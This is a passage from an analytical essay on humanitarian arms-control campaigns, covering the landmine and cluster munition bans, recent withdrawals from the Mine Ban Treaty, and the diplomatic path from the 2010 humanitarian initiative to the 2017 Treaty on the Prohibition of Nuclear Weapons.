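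The landmine and cluster munition treaties each depended on a core group of governments willing to run the negotiations. Canada, Norway, Austria and South Africa were prominent in the landmine group, and Norway, Ireland, New Zealand and Mexico in the cluster munition group. They circulated drafts, hosted conferences and worked closely with campaigners. Their decisive step was to leave the consensus forum after trying it and failing in public, which made it easier to tell hesitant allies that no other route was open. Diplomats used much the same sequence at the nuclear conferences of 2013 and 2014.

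### Who joined and what the others did

By November 2026 the Mine Ban Treaty had 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The agreements on blinding lasers and cluster munitions have fewer.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | CCW, by consensus | Separate conference | Separate conference |
| Adopted | 1995 | 1997 | 2008 |
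| In force | 1998 | 1999 | 2010 |
| Members | About 110 | 162 | 111 after Lithuania left in March 2025 |
| Major military powers outside | None of the Security Council's permanent five | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, South Korea | The same seven |

Britain and France belong to all three treaties, so having nuclear weapons does not stop a government from joining a humanitarian ban on some other weapon. All five permanent members of the Security Council joined the laser protocol because it required little of them. The two later treaties required much more, including the destruction of existing stocks, and most of the states with the largest stocks did not join.

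Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey, counts 94 member countries that have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. The conduct of non-members matters more for the argument about stigma. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with a drop in production and a virtual end to transfers. Landmine Monitor still lists twelve countries as producers because they have not renounced production, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines. The United States barely used anti-personnel mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf War. It also stopped selling cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia in 2016, after reports of civilian deaths in Yemen.

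It is unclear how much of this restraint the treaties caused. The United States banned mine exports in 1992, five years before the Mine Ban Treaty. The campaign against mines may have prompted that decision, or the army may have had little use for the weapon. In either case, the restraint weakened when a major war made the weapons useful again. Russia has mined Ukraine extensively since 2022. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines late in 2024.

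### The withdrawals

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian Latvian Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, they cited the threat from Russia and Belarus and asked for "flexibility and freedom of choice" for their forces. Finland soon followed. All five countries have now left, and Poland was the last to do so, on 20 February 2026. Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026) reports that Finland plans to buy a million domestically made mines for €100 million.

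Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations under the Mine Ban Treaty rather than withdrawing, because the treaty does not let a state at war complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends. Landmine Monitor calls the suspension unlawful and reports growing signs that Ukraine is using mines.

The ministers did not dispute the harm mines do to people, but argued that their countries needed them anyway, a kind of security argument the campaign had apparently defeated in the 1990s. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), from the Swedish defence research agency FOI, traces Finland's change of position to several causes, above all new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the fighting in Ukraine. If that is right, the finding that mines were of little military use did more to win the original ban than campaigners liked to admit. Once soldiers changed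 their minds about that finding, evidence about amputees was not enough to hold these governments to the ban.

The treaty's defenders can point out that the withdrawals have been confined to one region. Norway, which also borders Russia, remains a member, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined since the start of 2025. The five states that left had all joined late, between 2003 and 2012, and gave formal notice instead of quietly breaking the rules. Even so, they were law-abiding democracies that had accepted the humanitarian argument. A state that relies on nuclear weapons for its survival seems unlikely to feel the stigma more strongly than Finland did.

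### Keck and Sikkink on which causes succeed

The best-known explanation of why these campaigns won over so many governments comes from a book about activism in general, *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink. They compared international campaigns from the abolition of slavery to the human rights, environmental and women's movements of their own time. They found that campaigners organised most effectively around legal equality of opportunity and around bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a short and clear causal chain led to someone responsible.

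Keck and Sikkink reason that people in very different cultures recoil from injury to the innocent, and that people can see whom to blame and what to demand when the causal chain is short. Torture, for example, has a victim, a torturer and a government that could stop it. The poverty that follows a debt crisis may hurt far more people, but so many decisions connect the banker to the hungry child that it is hard to assign blame. Keck and Sikkink also noticed that campaigners against deforestation did better when they talked about the people who lived in the forest.

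Landmines fit Keck and Sikkink's finding almost perfectly, since a child steps on a mine that an army laid and the remedy is to stop laying mines. The finding fits badly with a threat that has not yet hurt anyone, because campaigners have no survivors to bring to a conference and the causal chain is only a forecast. Fewer organisations should therefore adopt such a cause, and governments should find it easier to put off.

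The laser protocol shows that a weapon can be banned before it has victims. But the potential victims were easy to imagine, because everyone knew what a blinded soldier was and specialists could explain exactly how a laser destroys a retina. A manufacturer was also advertising such a weapon in a sales leaflet, and the ban left every useful laser in service. Warnings of human extinction usually have none of these advantages.

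Keck and Sikkink mostly studied causes that activists had already taken up, which weakens their finding. The political scientist Charli Carpenter looked at neglected causes in *"Lost" Causes* (2014) and argued that much depends on whether a few well-connected organisations adopt an issue. The laser case also supports Carpenter's argument. Sweden raised the matter for years and met indifference. The injury it described was the same in 1986 as in 1995, but by 1995 the ICRC and Human Rights Watch had taken up the issue.

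## The humanitarian initiative and the nuclear ban treaty, 2010–2017

In April 2010 the ICRC took up nuclear weapons, as it had earlier taken up blinding lasers. Its president, Jakob Kellenberger, told diplomats in Geneva about Marcel Junod, an ICRC doctor who reached Hiroshima a month after the bombing. The bomb had killed or injured about nine in ten of the city's doctors and nurses, so hardly anyone was left to treat the burned. Kellenberger said the world still had no real means of helping the survivors of such an attack, and asked governments to negotiate a treaty to prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons.

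The next month, the parties to the NPT held their review conference in New York and agreed by consensus to express "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW* (Kmentt, 2021), by the Austrian diplomat who later organised the largest of the initiative's conferences, starts its account with this sentence. The five nuclear-weapon states accepted the wording, which required nothing new of them. But the word "any" mattered because it covers the use of even a single bomb. The NPT's 1968 preamble mentions only the devastation of "a nuclear war", and a government can agree that such a war would be terrible while planning for a limited use of the weapons.

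In November 2011 the world's Red Cross and Red Crescent societies resolved to press their governments for a ban.

### Norway calls a conference

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's foreign minister from 2005 to 2012 and later its prime minister, had been thinking about a ban before Kellenberger spoke. In *Disarmament* (2010), a lecture he gave in Oslo that February, he acknowledged "critical differences" between nuclear weapons and landmines or cluster munitions, but thought the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions held lessons for nuclear weapons. He believed it was possible for governments to develop norms against using nuclear weapons, "and even to outlaw them, without a consensus decision". He also wanted NATO, to which Norway belongs, to reconsider its doctrine of deterrence.

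Støre announced the conference in Norway's parliament, whose official record of the exchange is Stortinget's *Møte tirsdag den 17. april 2012 kl. 10* (2012). Snorre Serigstad Valen, a member of one of the governing parties, asked him what the government would do to prepare negotiations on a nuclear ban, and by when. Støre replied that it was time for a broad discussion of the humanitarian consequences of using the weapons, and that Norway was planning a conference in Oslo in spring 2013. He cited the 2010 NPT wording and the Red Cross resolution, and called humanitarian law "a new engine" for disarmament. He concluded from the landmine and cluster munition talks that governments should avoid a process in which those who want the least decide the most.

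Støre was careful about the ban itself. The coalition had promised to consider a separate convention against nuclear weapons if the 2010 review conference failed, but the conference had not quite failed. Støre told Valen that the government wanted a real and total ban, and that he could hardly imagine a world free of nuclear weapons without some binding instrument. But he warned that it could take time and gave no date.

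The Norwegian records show that Støre announced the Oslo conference and gave the reasons for it, and that two years earlier he had argued that states could outlaw nuclear weapons without consensus. They do not show who in the ministry first suggested a conference. Støre left the foreign ministry in September 2012, before the conference took place, and his successor, Espen Barth Eide, opened it. A committee of the Storting later credited the initiative to the government as a whole.

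In the same debate an opposition member, Torkil Åmland, said that nuclear weapons mattered far more to the great powers than landmines did. He thought it would help very little if every other state renounced them and the owners did not agree. Three days later the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of more than 200 organisations, welcomed the news in a press release (Article 36, *Norway announces conference in 2013 on humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons*, 2012). Its Norwegian coordinator asked governments to treat the meeting as a "stepping stone" towards negotiating a ban. Eide wrote afterwards, in a foreword to Borrie and Caughley's collection, that new legal instruments were "not the subject" of the conference. Rønbeck's *Taking a Different Starting Point* (2018) describes a "balancing act" for Norway, which belonged to a nuclear alliance and was also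 paying for the meeting. The ambiguity probably helped attendance, because a government could go to Oslo without endorsing a ban.

### From 16 states to 159

Two weeks after Støre's announcement, Switzerland read a joint statement on behalf of 16 states at an NPT meeting in Vienna. The list published by the news agency Pressenza includes two NATO members, Norway and Denmark. That October, 35 member and observer states presented a slightly revised version to the First Committee, according to Global Issues' *‘Humanitarian Diplomacy’ Fights Nukes* (2013). Later versions had 80 supporters in April 2013, 125 in October 2013 and 155 in October 2014. The sixth statement, on 28 April 2015, had 159, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Record 159 countries agree on inhumanity of nuclear weapons in joint statement* (2015).

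The wording of the joint statement changed as more states signed it. In 2012 the sponsors said that all states must intensify their efforts "to outlaw nuclear weapons". The final version, the NPT Review Conference's *Joint Statement on the Humanitarian Consequences of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), does not use the word "outlaw". It proposes "total elimination", a goal that all NPT parties had already accepted in principle, and sets no deadline.

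The wording of the joint statements affected whether Japan signed. In April 2013 it declined because the sponsors wanted nuclear weapons never to be used again "under any circumstances", which Japanese officials thought hard to reconcile with American nuclear protection. Japan signed that October. The phrase was still there, but the sponsors now also said that awareness of the consequences should underpin "all approaches" to disarmament, including, by implication, the gradual one that Japan preferred. The number of signatories grew from 16 to 159, but the later ones agreed to a milder text than the first 16 had.

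In a working paper for the NPT Review Conference (2015), fifteen governments reported that support for the statement came from all of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and from all the Pacific's developing island states. The UN's copy, *Humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons* (2015), lists the fifteen, which are the original 16 plus Sweden and minus Norway and Denmark. Norway and Denmark still signed the joint statement. Norway had changed government in 2013, and its new foreign minister, Børge Brende, told parliament in March 2015 that a ban would conflict with the country's NATO commitments, according to PNND's *Norway parliament debate on March 12, 2015* (2015).

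### Oslo and the aftermath of a single bomb

The conference met on 4 and 5 March 2013, with 127 states present. In his *Opening Statement at Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), Eide said that a full-scale nuclear exchange seemed less likely than before, but that the deliberate use of one or a few weapons had become more likely than a few decades earlier. This choice of scenario moved the discussion from extinction to what would happen to one city's hospitals, which relief agencies could estimate.

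The published summary of the expert evidence, available on the website of the Italian peace group PeaceLink, begins with how a nuclear weapon releases its energy. About half is released as blast, 35 per cent as heat and 15 per cent as radiation. All three make rescue harder. Blast wrecks hospitals and blocks the roads that ambulances need. Heat leaves more people with severe burns than any country has beds for, and a badly burned patient may need weeks of intensive care. Radiation keeps rescuers away, because a relief agency cannot send staff into fallout before somebody has measured it, and few agencies have the equipment or training.

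*Documents Related to the Conferences on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) includes Eide's summary of the meeting. He concluded that any state or international body was "unlikely" to be able to deal adequately with the immediate emergency after a nuclear explosion, and that it might be impossible to build that capacity even if someone tried. He also concluded that past use and testing had shown how destructive the weapons were, immediately and over the long term, and that the effects of an explosion would cross borders, whatever its cause.

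### An argument that left deterrence alone

The first conclusion became the central claim of the humanitarian initiative. Diplomats liked it because it supports a simple argument for eliminating nuclear weapons. If a nuclear weapon explodes in a city, nobody can give the survivors adequate help. An explosion is possible, if only by accident. The only real protection is therefore prevention, and the only certain way to prevent an explosion is to have no nuclear weapons.

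A government that believes in deterrence can accept everything in this argument except the last step. Deterrence is meant to prevent nuclear weapons from being used, and how well it does so does not depend on how many hospital beds there are for burn victims. A delegate from an umbrella state could therefore agree in public, without criticising an ally's defence policy, that no adequate response was possible. The claim also did not depend on secret information. In most disarmament talks the nuclear-armed states know far more than anyone else about the weapons and the plans for using them, but the experts on relief were the Red Cross, UN agencies and health ministries.

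The American delegation took this position in Vienna in 2014. In the text that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, it said that the United States worked to reduce nuclear weapons and to extend "the nearly 70 year record of non-use" because it understood the consequences of using them. It added that the United States did not support a ban, a convention or a fixed timetable. The humanitarian argument thus brought states with opposite policies to the same conference, but it could not settle their disagreement, because it does not show that a ban would make a nuclear explosion less likely.

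Kmentt would give the findings about the consequences of nuclear weapons more weight, because he thinks they bear on deterrence. He reasons that a government relying on deterrence has to weigh its belief that nuclear weapons prevent large wars against the knowledge that deterrence can fail, and that the worse the consequences, the less sense it makes to take that risk. He complains that the nuclear-weapon states acknowledged the consequences only in general terms and turned every discussion of them into criticism of a possible ban. His argument about deterrence is reasonable, but it needs an estimate of how likely deterrence is to fail, which relief agencies could not provide. The next two conferences spent more time on that likelihood.

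The chairs also became more confident about the claim. In March 2013 Eide said that adequate relief was "unlikely". Eleven months later, the Mexican chair's summary called it "a fact" that no state or international organization could provide it, though there was apparently little new evidence about relief. The Austrian chair in Vienna was more exact, limiting the claim to an explosion "in a populated area" and acknowledging that preparation might do some good, for instance after a terrorist attack with an improvised device.

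### Nayarit and Vienna: famine and near-accidents

Mexico hosted 146 states in Nayarit on 13 and 14 February 2014, and Austria hosted 158 in Vienna on 8 and 9 December. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke at both conferences, and people harmed by nuclear tests also spoke in Vienna. The American delegation in Vienna acknowledged that radioactive particles from American tests "found their way into our children".

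The main new scientific evidence concerned famine. Studies in the 1980s had dealt with a war between the superpowers. From 2007, American climate scientists including Alan Robock and Owen Toon modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each dropped 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs on the other's cities. They estimated that the fires would put about five million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and cool the planet by more than 1°C for several years. Crop models based on these results projected that American maize harvests would fall by about 10 per cent over a decade, and Chinese rice harvests by about a fifth in the first four years. In 2013 Ira Helfand, a physician who had spoken in Oslo, estimated that such a war would put two billion people at risk of starvation, mostly because they were poor or already badly fed. Governments in Africa and Latin America therefore faced a threat to their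 own food supply from a war on another continent.

These figures are less certain than the evidence about hospitals because they depend on how much soot the fires would make and how high it would rise. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled the same war and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to wash it out, with little effect on the climate. Robock's group disputed the team's assumptions about how much fuel there was to burn. Also, Helfand's figure of two billion was an estimate of how many people would be in danger, not how many would die.

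The other new subject was near-accidents, which countered the objection that nobody would ever use the weapons. In April 2014, between the two conferences, researchers at Chatham House, a British institute, published a study of 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when somebody came close to using nuclear weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a satellite warning of five American missiles and reported it as a false alarm, mostly on instinct. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and the warning reached President Yeltsin. The journalist Eric Schlosser had recently described a 1961 accident in which an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode.

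Critics of deterrence see such cases as a run of luck that will end some day, while defenders can reply that the safeguards, human or mechanical, held every time. Thirteen incidents without an explosion do not show which view is right. The Austrian chair avoided this problem in the Vienna summary by arguing that, given what was at stake, the risk was unacceptable "even if the probability is considered low".

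The chairs in Nayarit and Vienna went further than Eide. The Mexican chair, Juan Manuel Gómez Robledo, called for a diplomatic process, with a specific timeframe, leading to "a legally binding instrument", and declared Nayarit "a point of no return". He argued that governments had in the past outlawed weapons before eliminating them. In Vienna the chair reported that no comprehensive legal rule prohibited the possession, transfer, production and use of nuclear weapons everywhere. He also challenged deterrence, which the initiative had earlier left aside, writing that limiting the weapons to deterrence did not remove the possibility of their use.

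The chairs wrote these summaries on their own authority, without asking the delegates to approve them. As a result, no delegation could block a summary, but the summaries committed no government other than the host's.

### From a pledge to a treaty

At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria pledged, "solely in her national capacity", to work with others to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons" and to help "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" them. Other governments began to sign, and in 2015 the Austrian Pledge became the Humanitarian Pledge. CNDP India's *Humanitarian Pledge* reproduces the version that 108 countries had endorsed, and the total eventually reached 127. The text did not call for a ban treaty, so a government could sign it and still think the gap should be filled by a treaty negotiated with the nuclear-armed states.

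The 2015 NPT review conference made waiting for those states less attractive. It ended in May without an agreed document. Pugwash's *Statement on the 2015 NPT Review Conference* (2015) links this failure to a dispute over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The humanitarian initiative did not cause the failure, but its supporters could now say they had tried the usual forum first, as the core groups on landmines and cluster munitions had done.

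In December 2015 the General Assembly endorsed the Humanitarian Pledge by 139 votes to 29, with 17 abstentions. It also set up a working group open to all states, by 138 votes to 12, with 34 abstentions. The group met in Geneva during 2016 without any of the nuclear-armed states. It discussed several designs, including a full convention that would set out how to dismantle and verify every arsenal, and a short treaty that would prohibit the weapons and leave the details of elimination for later. Most participants chose the short treaty. Kmentt explains that it was the only potentially transformative step that states without nuclear weapons could take by themselves.

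The chair had hoped the group would adopt its report by consensus. On the last day, 19 August, Australia asked for a vote, and the report passed by 68 to 22 with 13 abstentions. It recommended that the General Assembly call a conference in 2017 to negotiate a ban. The First Committee agreed on 27 October by 123 to 38 with 16 abstentions, and the full Assembly followed on 23 December by 113 to 35 with 13 abstentions. Norway, where the conferences had begun, voted against. Fewer states voted in December, probably more because it was two days before Christmas than because they had changed their minds. The resolution applied the Assembly's rules to the conference, so delegates could decide by a two-thirds vote.

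Negotiators met in New York for a week in March 2017 and three more from mid-June, with Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica presiding. On 7 July they adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against, and Singapore abstained.

Support fell from 159 states for the joint statement to 139 for the pledge resolution, 123 for negotiations and 122 for the treaty. These figures are only roughly comparable because the forums and attendance differed, but the largest losses came as the texts moved from concern about consequences towards a ban. Japan and Norway, for example, supported the joint statement in 2015 and opposed the negotiations in 2016.

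### What the treaty prohibits

Article 1 of the TPNW bars members from ever developing, testing, producing, acquiring, possessing, stockpiling, transferring, receiving, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It also bars them from helping or encouraging anyone else to do any of these things, and from letting another state station nuclear weapons on their territory. The ban on threats is aimed at deterrence, which consists of a threat to use the weapons, and the bans on encouragement and stationing are aimed at umbrella states. The Mine Ban Treaty does not ban threats, because hardly any state relies on threatening to lay mines for its defence.

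A nuclear-armed state can destroy its weapons before joining the treaty and then prove that it has done so, or it can join first, take its weapons off operational status at once and destroy them according to an agreed plan with deadlines. The treaty leaves members to choose an international authority to verify the destruction. The negotiators could hardly have gone into more detail without the states that know how the warheads are built, but the hardest part of disarmament is still to be worked out. The treaty requires other members to keep at least the inspection agreements they already have. Opponents have called this too weak, while Kmentt replies that it commits many states to a higher standard than the NPT requires.

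### Survival and suffering in the same texts

All the main texts of the humanitarian initiative discuss the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, but they differ in what they say about the survival of humanity.

| Text | What it adds about survival | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, May 2012 (16 states) | A continuing "threat of nuclear annihilation" | Efforts to "outlaw" the weapons |
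| Oslo summary, March 2013 | Nothing | Further discussion |
| Joint statement, April 2013 (80 states) | Non-use is in the interest of "the very survival of humanity" | Total elimination |
| Nayarit summary, February 2014 | Nothing | A legally binding instrument |
| Vienna summary, December 2014 | A detonation "could even threaten the survival of humankind" | Elimination, with several views on how |
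| Austrian Pledge, December 2014 | Both of the previous survival claims, in similar words | Filling the "legal gap" |
| Joint statement, April 2015 (159 states) | The "very survival" sentence, plus "deep implications for human survival" | Total elimination |
| Treaty preamble, July 2017 | "Grave implications for human survival" | Prohibition and elimination |

The Oslo and Nayarit summaries, the two that did not mention human survival, followed the experts' presentations most closely. No speaker had shown that humanity might die out. The famine research came closest to showing this, but even its worst estimate left most people alive. The Vienna summary and the pledge are also careless about scale, because both link the threat to survival to a single "nuclear weapon detonation" or "explosion". One bomb could destroy a city, but it could threaten the species only by starting a much larger war,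 and neither text explains that step.

Diplomats seem to have used the survival phrase mainly to explain why every state had a right to be heard. In the 2015 joint statement, it comes just before the claim that all states share responsibility for preventing nuclear use. The sponsors also treated extinction warnings as part of the humanitarian tradition. They wrote that the humanitarian consequences had been known since 1945, citing as evidence the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the General Assembly's 1978 special session, both of which were chiefly about survival.

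Supporters of deterrence also invoked the survival of humanity. Two days after the 159 states delivered their statement, Australia read out a rival one for 26 countries, most of them umbrella states (also reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies). While the 159 had said that the survival of humanity required that nuclear *weapons* never be used again, under any circumstances, the 26 said it required that nuclear *war* never occur. A US ally could endorse this wording and still rely on deterrence. The 26 added that there were "no short cuts" to disarmament and that it needed the cooperation of nuclear-armed states. Finland, Georgia, Iceland and Japan signed both statements.

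Survival has a smaller place in the treaty. The negotiators left out the "very survival of humanity" sentence and kept only the reference to "grave implications for human survival", the first item in a list that also covers the environment, development, the world economy, food and health. Most of that list comes almost word for word from the 2015 joint statement. The same paragraph ends with the disproportionate impact of nuclear weapons on women and girls, partly because of radiation. Other paragraphs of the preamble deal with the suffering of the *hibakusha*, the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the harm done to people by nuclear tests, and the rules of humanitarian law. The preamble would support the same prohibitions without the words about survival. The treaty also obliges members to care for victims of nuclear use and testing under their jurisdiction and to clean up contaminated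 land, duties that do not follow from the extinction argument.

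## Did the humanitarian argument persuade states or organise those already convinced?

In December 1996, a few months after the International Court of Justice gave its opinion, the General Assembly called on governments to start negotiating a convention that would prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons. The vote was 115 to 22, with 32 abstentions. Malaysia, which had proposed the text, introduced a new version each year, and a large majority passed it each time. In July 2017, after three conferences that covered hospitals, famine and near-accidents, 122 states adopted the TPNW.

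The two majorities are so close in size that the humanitarian initiative may have changed few minds. But the comparison doesn't settle the question, because the lists of states are not identical and an Assembly resolution commits a government to less than a treaty does. If the argument persuaded governments, some of them should have changed position after hearing it, whereas if it organised governments that already agreed, much the same states should have started doing something new.

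### A majority that already existed

Most of the 122 states that voted for the TPNW had little to give up. More than a hundred states belong to nuclear-weapon-free zones in Latin America, the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia, all created before the TPNW. Members of these zones promise by treaty not to possess nuclear weapons or let anyone station them on their territory. Many also belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 countries that formed outside both Cold War blocs and has long campaigned for nuclear disarmament. For such states, the TPNW largely repeated existing duties and policies.

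Opposition also followed existing alliances. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that most of the countries that opposed negotiations or abstained in December 2016 relied to some degree on an ally's nuclear deterrent. An observer could have predicted most of the votes from states' membership of alliances and nuclear-weapon-free zones, without knowing which delegates had attended the Oslo conference.

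But the zones and the Non-Aligned Movement cannot explain the timing. Most of the zones existed by 1996, and for years afterwards the majority passed its annual resolution and no negotiations followed. One reason is that the majority was asking for a full convention, which the nuclear-armed states could prevent by staying away. Ritchie and Egeland (2018), in *The Diplomacy of Resistance*, think it was important that the Non-Aligned Movement and several campaign groups came to accept a simple ban as an interim step. ICAN itself still promoted a full convention in its strategy paper of August 2010, before changing course. These supporters had wanted nuclear weapons abolished all along and changed their minds only about the method.

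### Resentment of the NPT

Thakur (2017) describes the treaty as a result of disillusionment with the NPT. Müller and Wunderlich (2020), in *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, call it a "daring act of self-empowerment" by the nuclear have-nots. On this view, governments acted more because they were tired of an unequal bargain than because they had learned about the burns or famine that nuclear weapons can cause.

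Many speeches support this. In 2014, New Zealand told the First Committee that the NPT never gave anyone a permanent right to nuclear weapons, and asked "if not now, when?" At the 2015 NPT conference, South Africa's delegation said it was time to end what amounted to "nuclear apartheid". The Jamaican diplomat Shorna-Kay Richards said of the states without nuclear weapons, "We have agency."

Ritchie and Egeland collect these statements, along with campaign material and interview evidence, and interpret the process as resistance to the major powers. In their account, supporters of the initiative could not force anyone to disarm, so they attacked the ideas that made possessing nuclear weapons look normal and responsible. But Ritchie and Egeland also show that campaigners deliberately cultivated the language of revolt. Beatrice Fihn, ICAN's executive director, wrote of an "uprising" partly to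 bring one about, and ICAN's Twitter account announced "We are the resistance" beside a picture of Princess Leia from *Star Wars*. Governments' speeches about rebellion may therefore reflect the campaign's message as well as what those governments privately wanted.

Resentment also predated 2010. The bargain had been unequal since 1968, and many governments had disliked making it permanent in 1995. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Review of the consequences for Norway of ratifying the Treaty* (2018) explains the timing better by listing the disappointments that followed the hopeful NPT conference of 2010: no further cuts in arsenals, little prospect of the test ban entering into force, hardly any progress towards a treaty on fissile material, and then the failed conference of 2015.

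Few of the resentful governments wanted to abandon the NPT, as a dispute over one clause of the new treaty shows. Considine watched the last negotiating session in New York and interviewed campaigners there. An early draft promised that the new treaty would not affect states' "rights and obligations" under the NPT. Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and others objected that this might place the NPT above the new treaty. The revised clause protected obligations under existing agreements only "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". Other delegations wanted to delete this condition because they feared it put the new treaty above the NPT. Austria, Brazil and South Africa insisted on keeping it, but also insisted that the two treaties complemented each other. South Africa took this position even though it had complained of nuclear apartheid and the NPT recognised five nuclear-weapon states.

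### Lunches, grants and a plan

Egeland (2019), in *Oslo's "new Track"*, finds that a new legal instrument outlawing nuclear weapons was a key aim of Norway's centre-left government from 2010. He draws on interviews with senior figures and on internal papers that Norway's foreign ministry released under freedom of information rules. He therefore rejects the idea that the treaty was an outburst of frustration. His finding also contradicts the claim that radicals hijacked a modest inquiry into consequences, and it makes the government's later vagueness, including Eide's assurance that the Oslo conference was not about new legal instruments, look at least partly tactical.

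Ritchie and Egeland trace the initiative to lunches in 2009 and 2010 among people who had worked together on the cluster munitions treaty. Money, mainly from Norway, then paid for several years of research at the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, and at the International Law and Policy Institute, a think tank in Oslo. Campaign groups with experience of other weapons received grants to work on nuclear ones. ICAN, still fairly small in 2012, got financial and administrative help to run an office in Geneva, and Norway made it the official civil society partner for the Oslo conference. There was little press coverage or public protest, so the organisers concentrated on diplomats. They also tended to leave out campaigners who doubted that a ban was a good idea.

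According to an article by Borrie, Spies and Wan, who all worked for the UN, Switzerland and Norway paid for a workshop on humanitarian approaches in the Swiss resort of Glion in June 2011. That September the Oslo think tank gathered experts in Amersham, England, and several of them later helped bring about the humanitarian conferences.

This explanation is the best documented, and it fits the timing. But some of the people who tell it were involved. Borrie went to several of the early meetings. Ritchie worked with UNIDIR from 2013 to 2018 in support of the initiative and the treaty, and was part of its delegation at the final negotiations. Participants know about informal meetings, such as lunches, that no archive records, but they also have a motive to believe those meetings mattered. Skill and money also could not produce support everywhere, since the organisers won over very few umbrella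 states and eventually lost Norway.

### What the humanitarian frame added

Carpenter, the political scientist who studied neglected causes, gives the humanitarian frame more credit. She wrote that describing these weapons as a humanitarian evil "played a crucial role in the success of negotiations" (quoted in UMass Amherst's *Charli Carpenter Writes About the Movement Against Nuclear Weapons*, 2024). Borrie and colleagues are more cautious. They ask how far the attempt to change states' framing was a factor, and also examine the work of ICAN, the UN and the Red Cross. They use the case to identify limits in the standard theory that networks of advocates create new norms, and they call for more evidence.

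That caution seems right, because most of this research draws on Oslo, Geneva and New York, where it is hard to learn why a foreign ministry in Accra or Bangkok decided as it did. Researchers can easily show that delegates repeated the humanitarian argument, but it is much harder to show that the argument persuaded them.

The humanitarian frame did change who felt entitled to speak. In his closing remarks in Oslo, Eide said that once humanitarian concerns came first, disarmament became "everybody's concern", and that states without nuclear weapons had as much right to care about it as those with them. According to Ritchie and Egeland, the humanitarian conferences of 2013 and 2014 drew more states than the NPT meetings of the same years. The Australian scholar Marianne Hanson sees this as the initiative's main achievement. In her interpretation, a few governments had shaped the nuclear order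 on their own terms, and people had come to see nuclear weapons and deterrence as normal in international life. The initiative, in her view, gave other states freedom to act that they had lacked under the NPT. She does not claim that it changed the practices of the nuclear-weapon states, and expects any effect on them to be slow.

The humanitarian frame also helped organisers because it looked politically unthreatening. Conservative churches, aid agencies and governments from every continent could support it without agreeing on much else. A campaign based only on the charge of nuclear apartheid would probably have put off some of them. The argument's persuasive effect is therefore hard to separate from its usefulness to organisers.

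The humanitarian argument had much less effect on states that opposed the nuclear ban. Considine points out that governments outside the landmine treaty mostly did not defend landmines, which helped that ban. But Britain, France and the United States denounced the nuclear ban and said they would never join. They could still profess to want a world without nuclear weapons because they attacked the treaty as a bad way to get there. The debate then shifted from the legitimacy of the weapons to the legitimacy of the treaty.

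In *A contestation of nuclear ontologies*, Ritchie (2022) used software to code government and campaign statements, reports and working papers from 2010 onwards. He concluded that the two camps hold largely incompatible views of the world. One regards deterrence as a permanent necessity among predatory states, while the other regards it as a political choice. He thinks this is why efforts to "build bridges" between them keep failing. Public statements probably exaggerate the gap, since delegates read out official positions and keep their doubts to themselves. Even so, a persuasive argument should have had some visible effect on seven years of speeches by nuclear-armed states and their allies, but Ritchie finds that positions hardened.

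The humanitarian argument seems to have convinced many governments that they could act without the nuclear-armed states. There is much less evidence that it convinced governments that had previously wanted nuclear weapons, or an ally's protection, to do without them. Such evidence would have to come from governments that took the argument seriously and had something to lose by joining a ban.

### Norway

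Norway supported the initiative but opposed the ban after a change of government. A Conservative-led coalition took office in October 2013, seven months after the Oslo conference. Its foreign minister, Børge Brende, had previously headed the Norwegian Red Cross, where he had tried to get the centre-left government to support a ban, according to the news site newsinenglish.no. He had made the humanitarian argument himself, so he almost certainly understood it.

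As minister he went on praising the initiative, but he did not think the humanitarian case required a ban. In May 2015 he found it encouraging that humanitarian consequences had become "an integral part" of disarmament discussions (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Norway disappointed over lack of consensus at NPT Review Conference*, 2015). In that March's parliamentary debate, which PNND translated, the speakers also disagreed far more about NATO and Russia than about the effects of nuclear weapons. The Conservative Øyvind Halleraker said that all sensible people opposed the use of nuclear weapons and its cruel consequences, but argued that deterrence prevented their use. He pointed to Russia's claim, made the day before, that it had a right to deploy nuclear weapons in Crimea. Labour, now in opposition, wanted Norway to lead work towards a ban, and the Christian Democrats also supported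 one.

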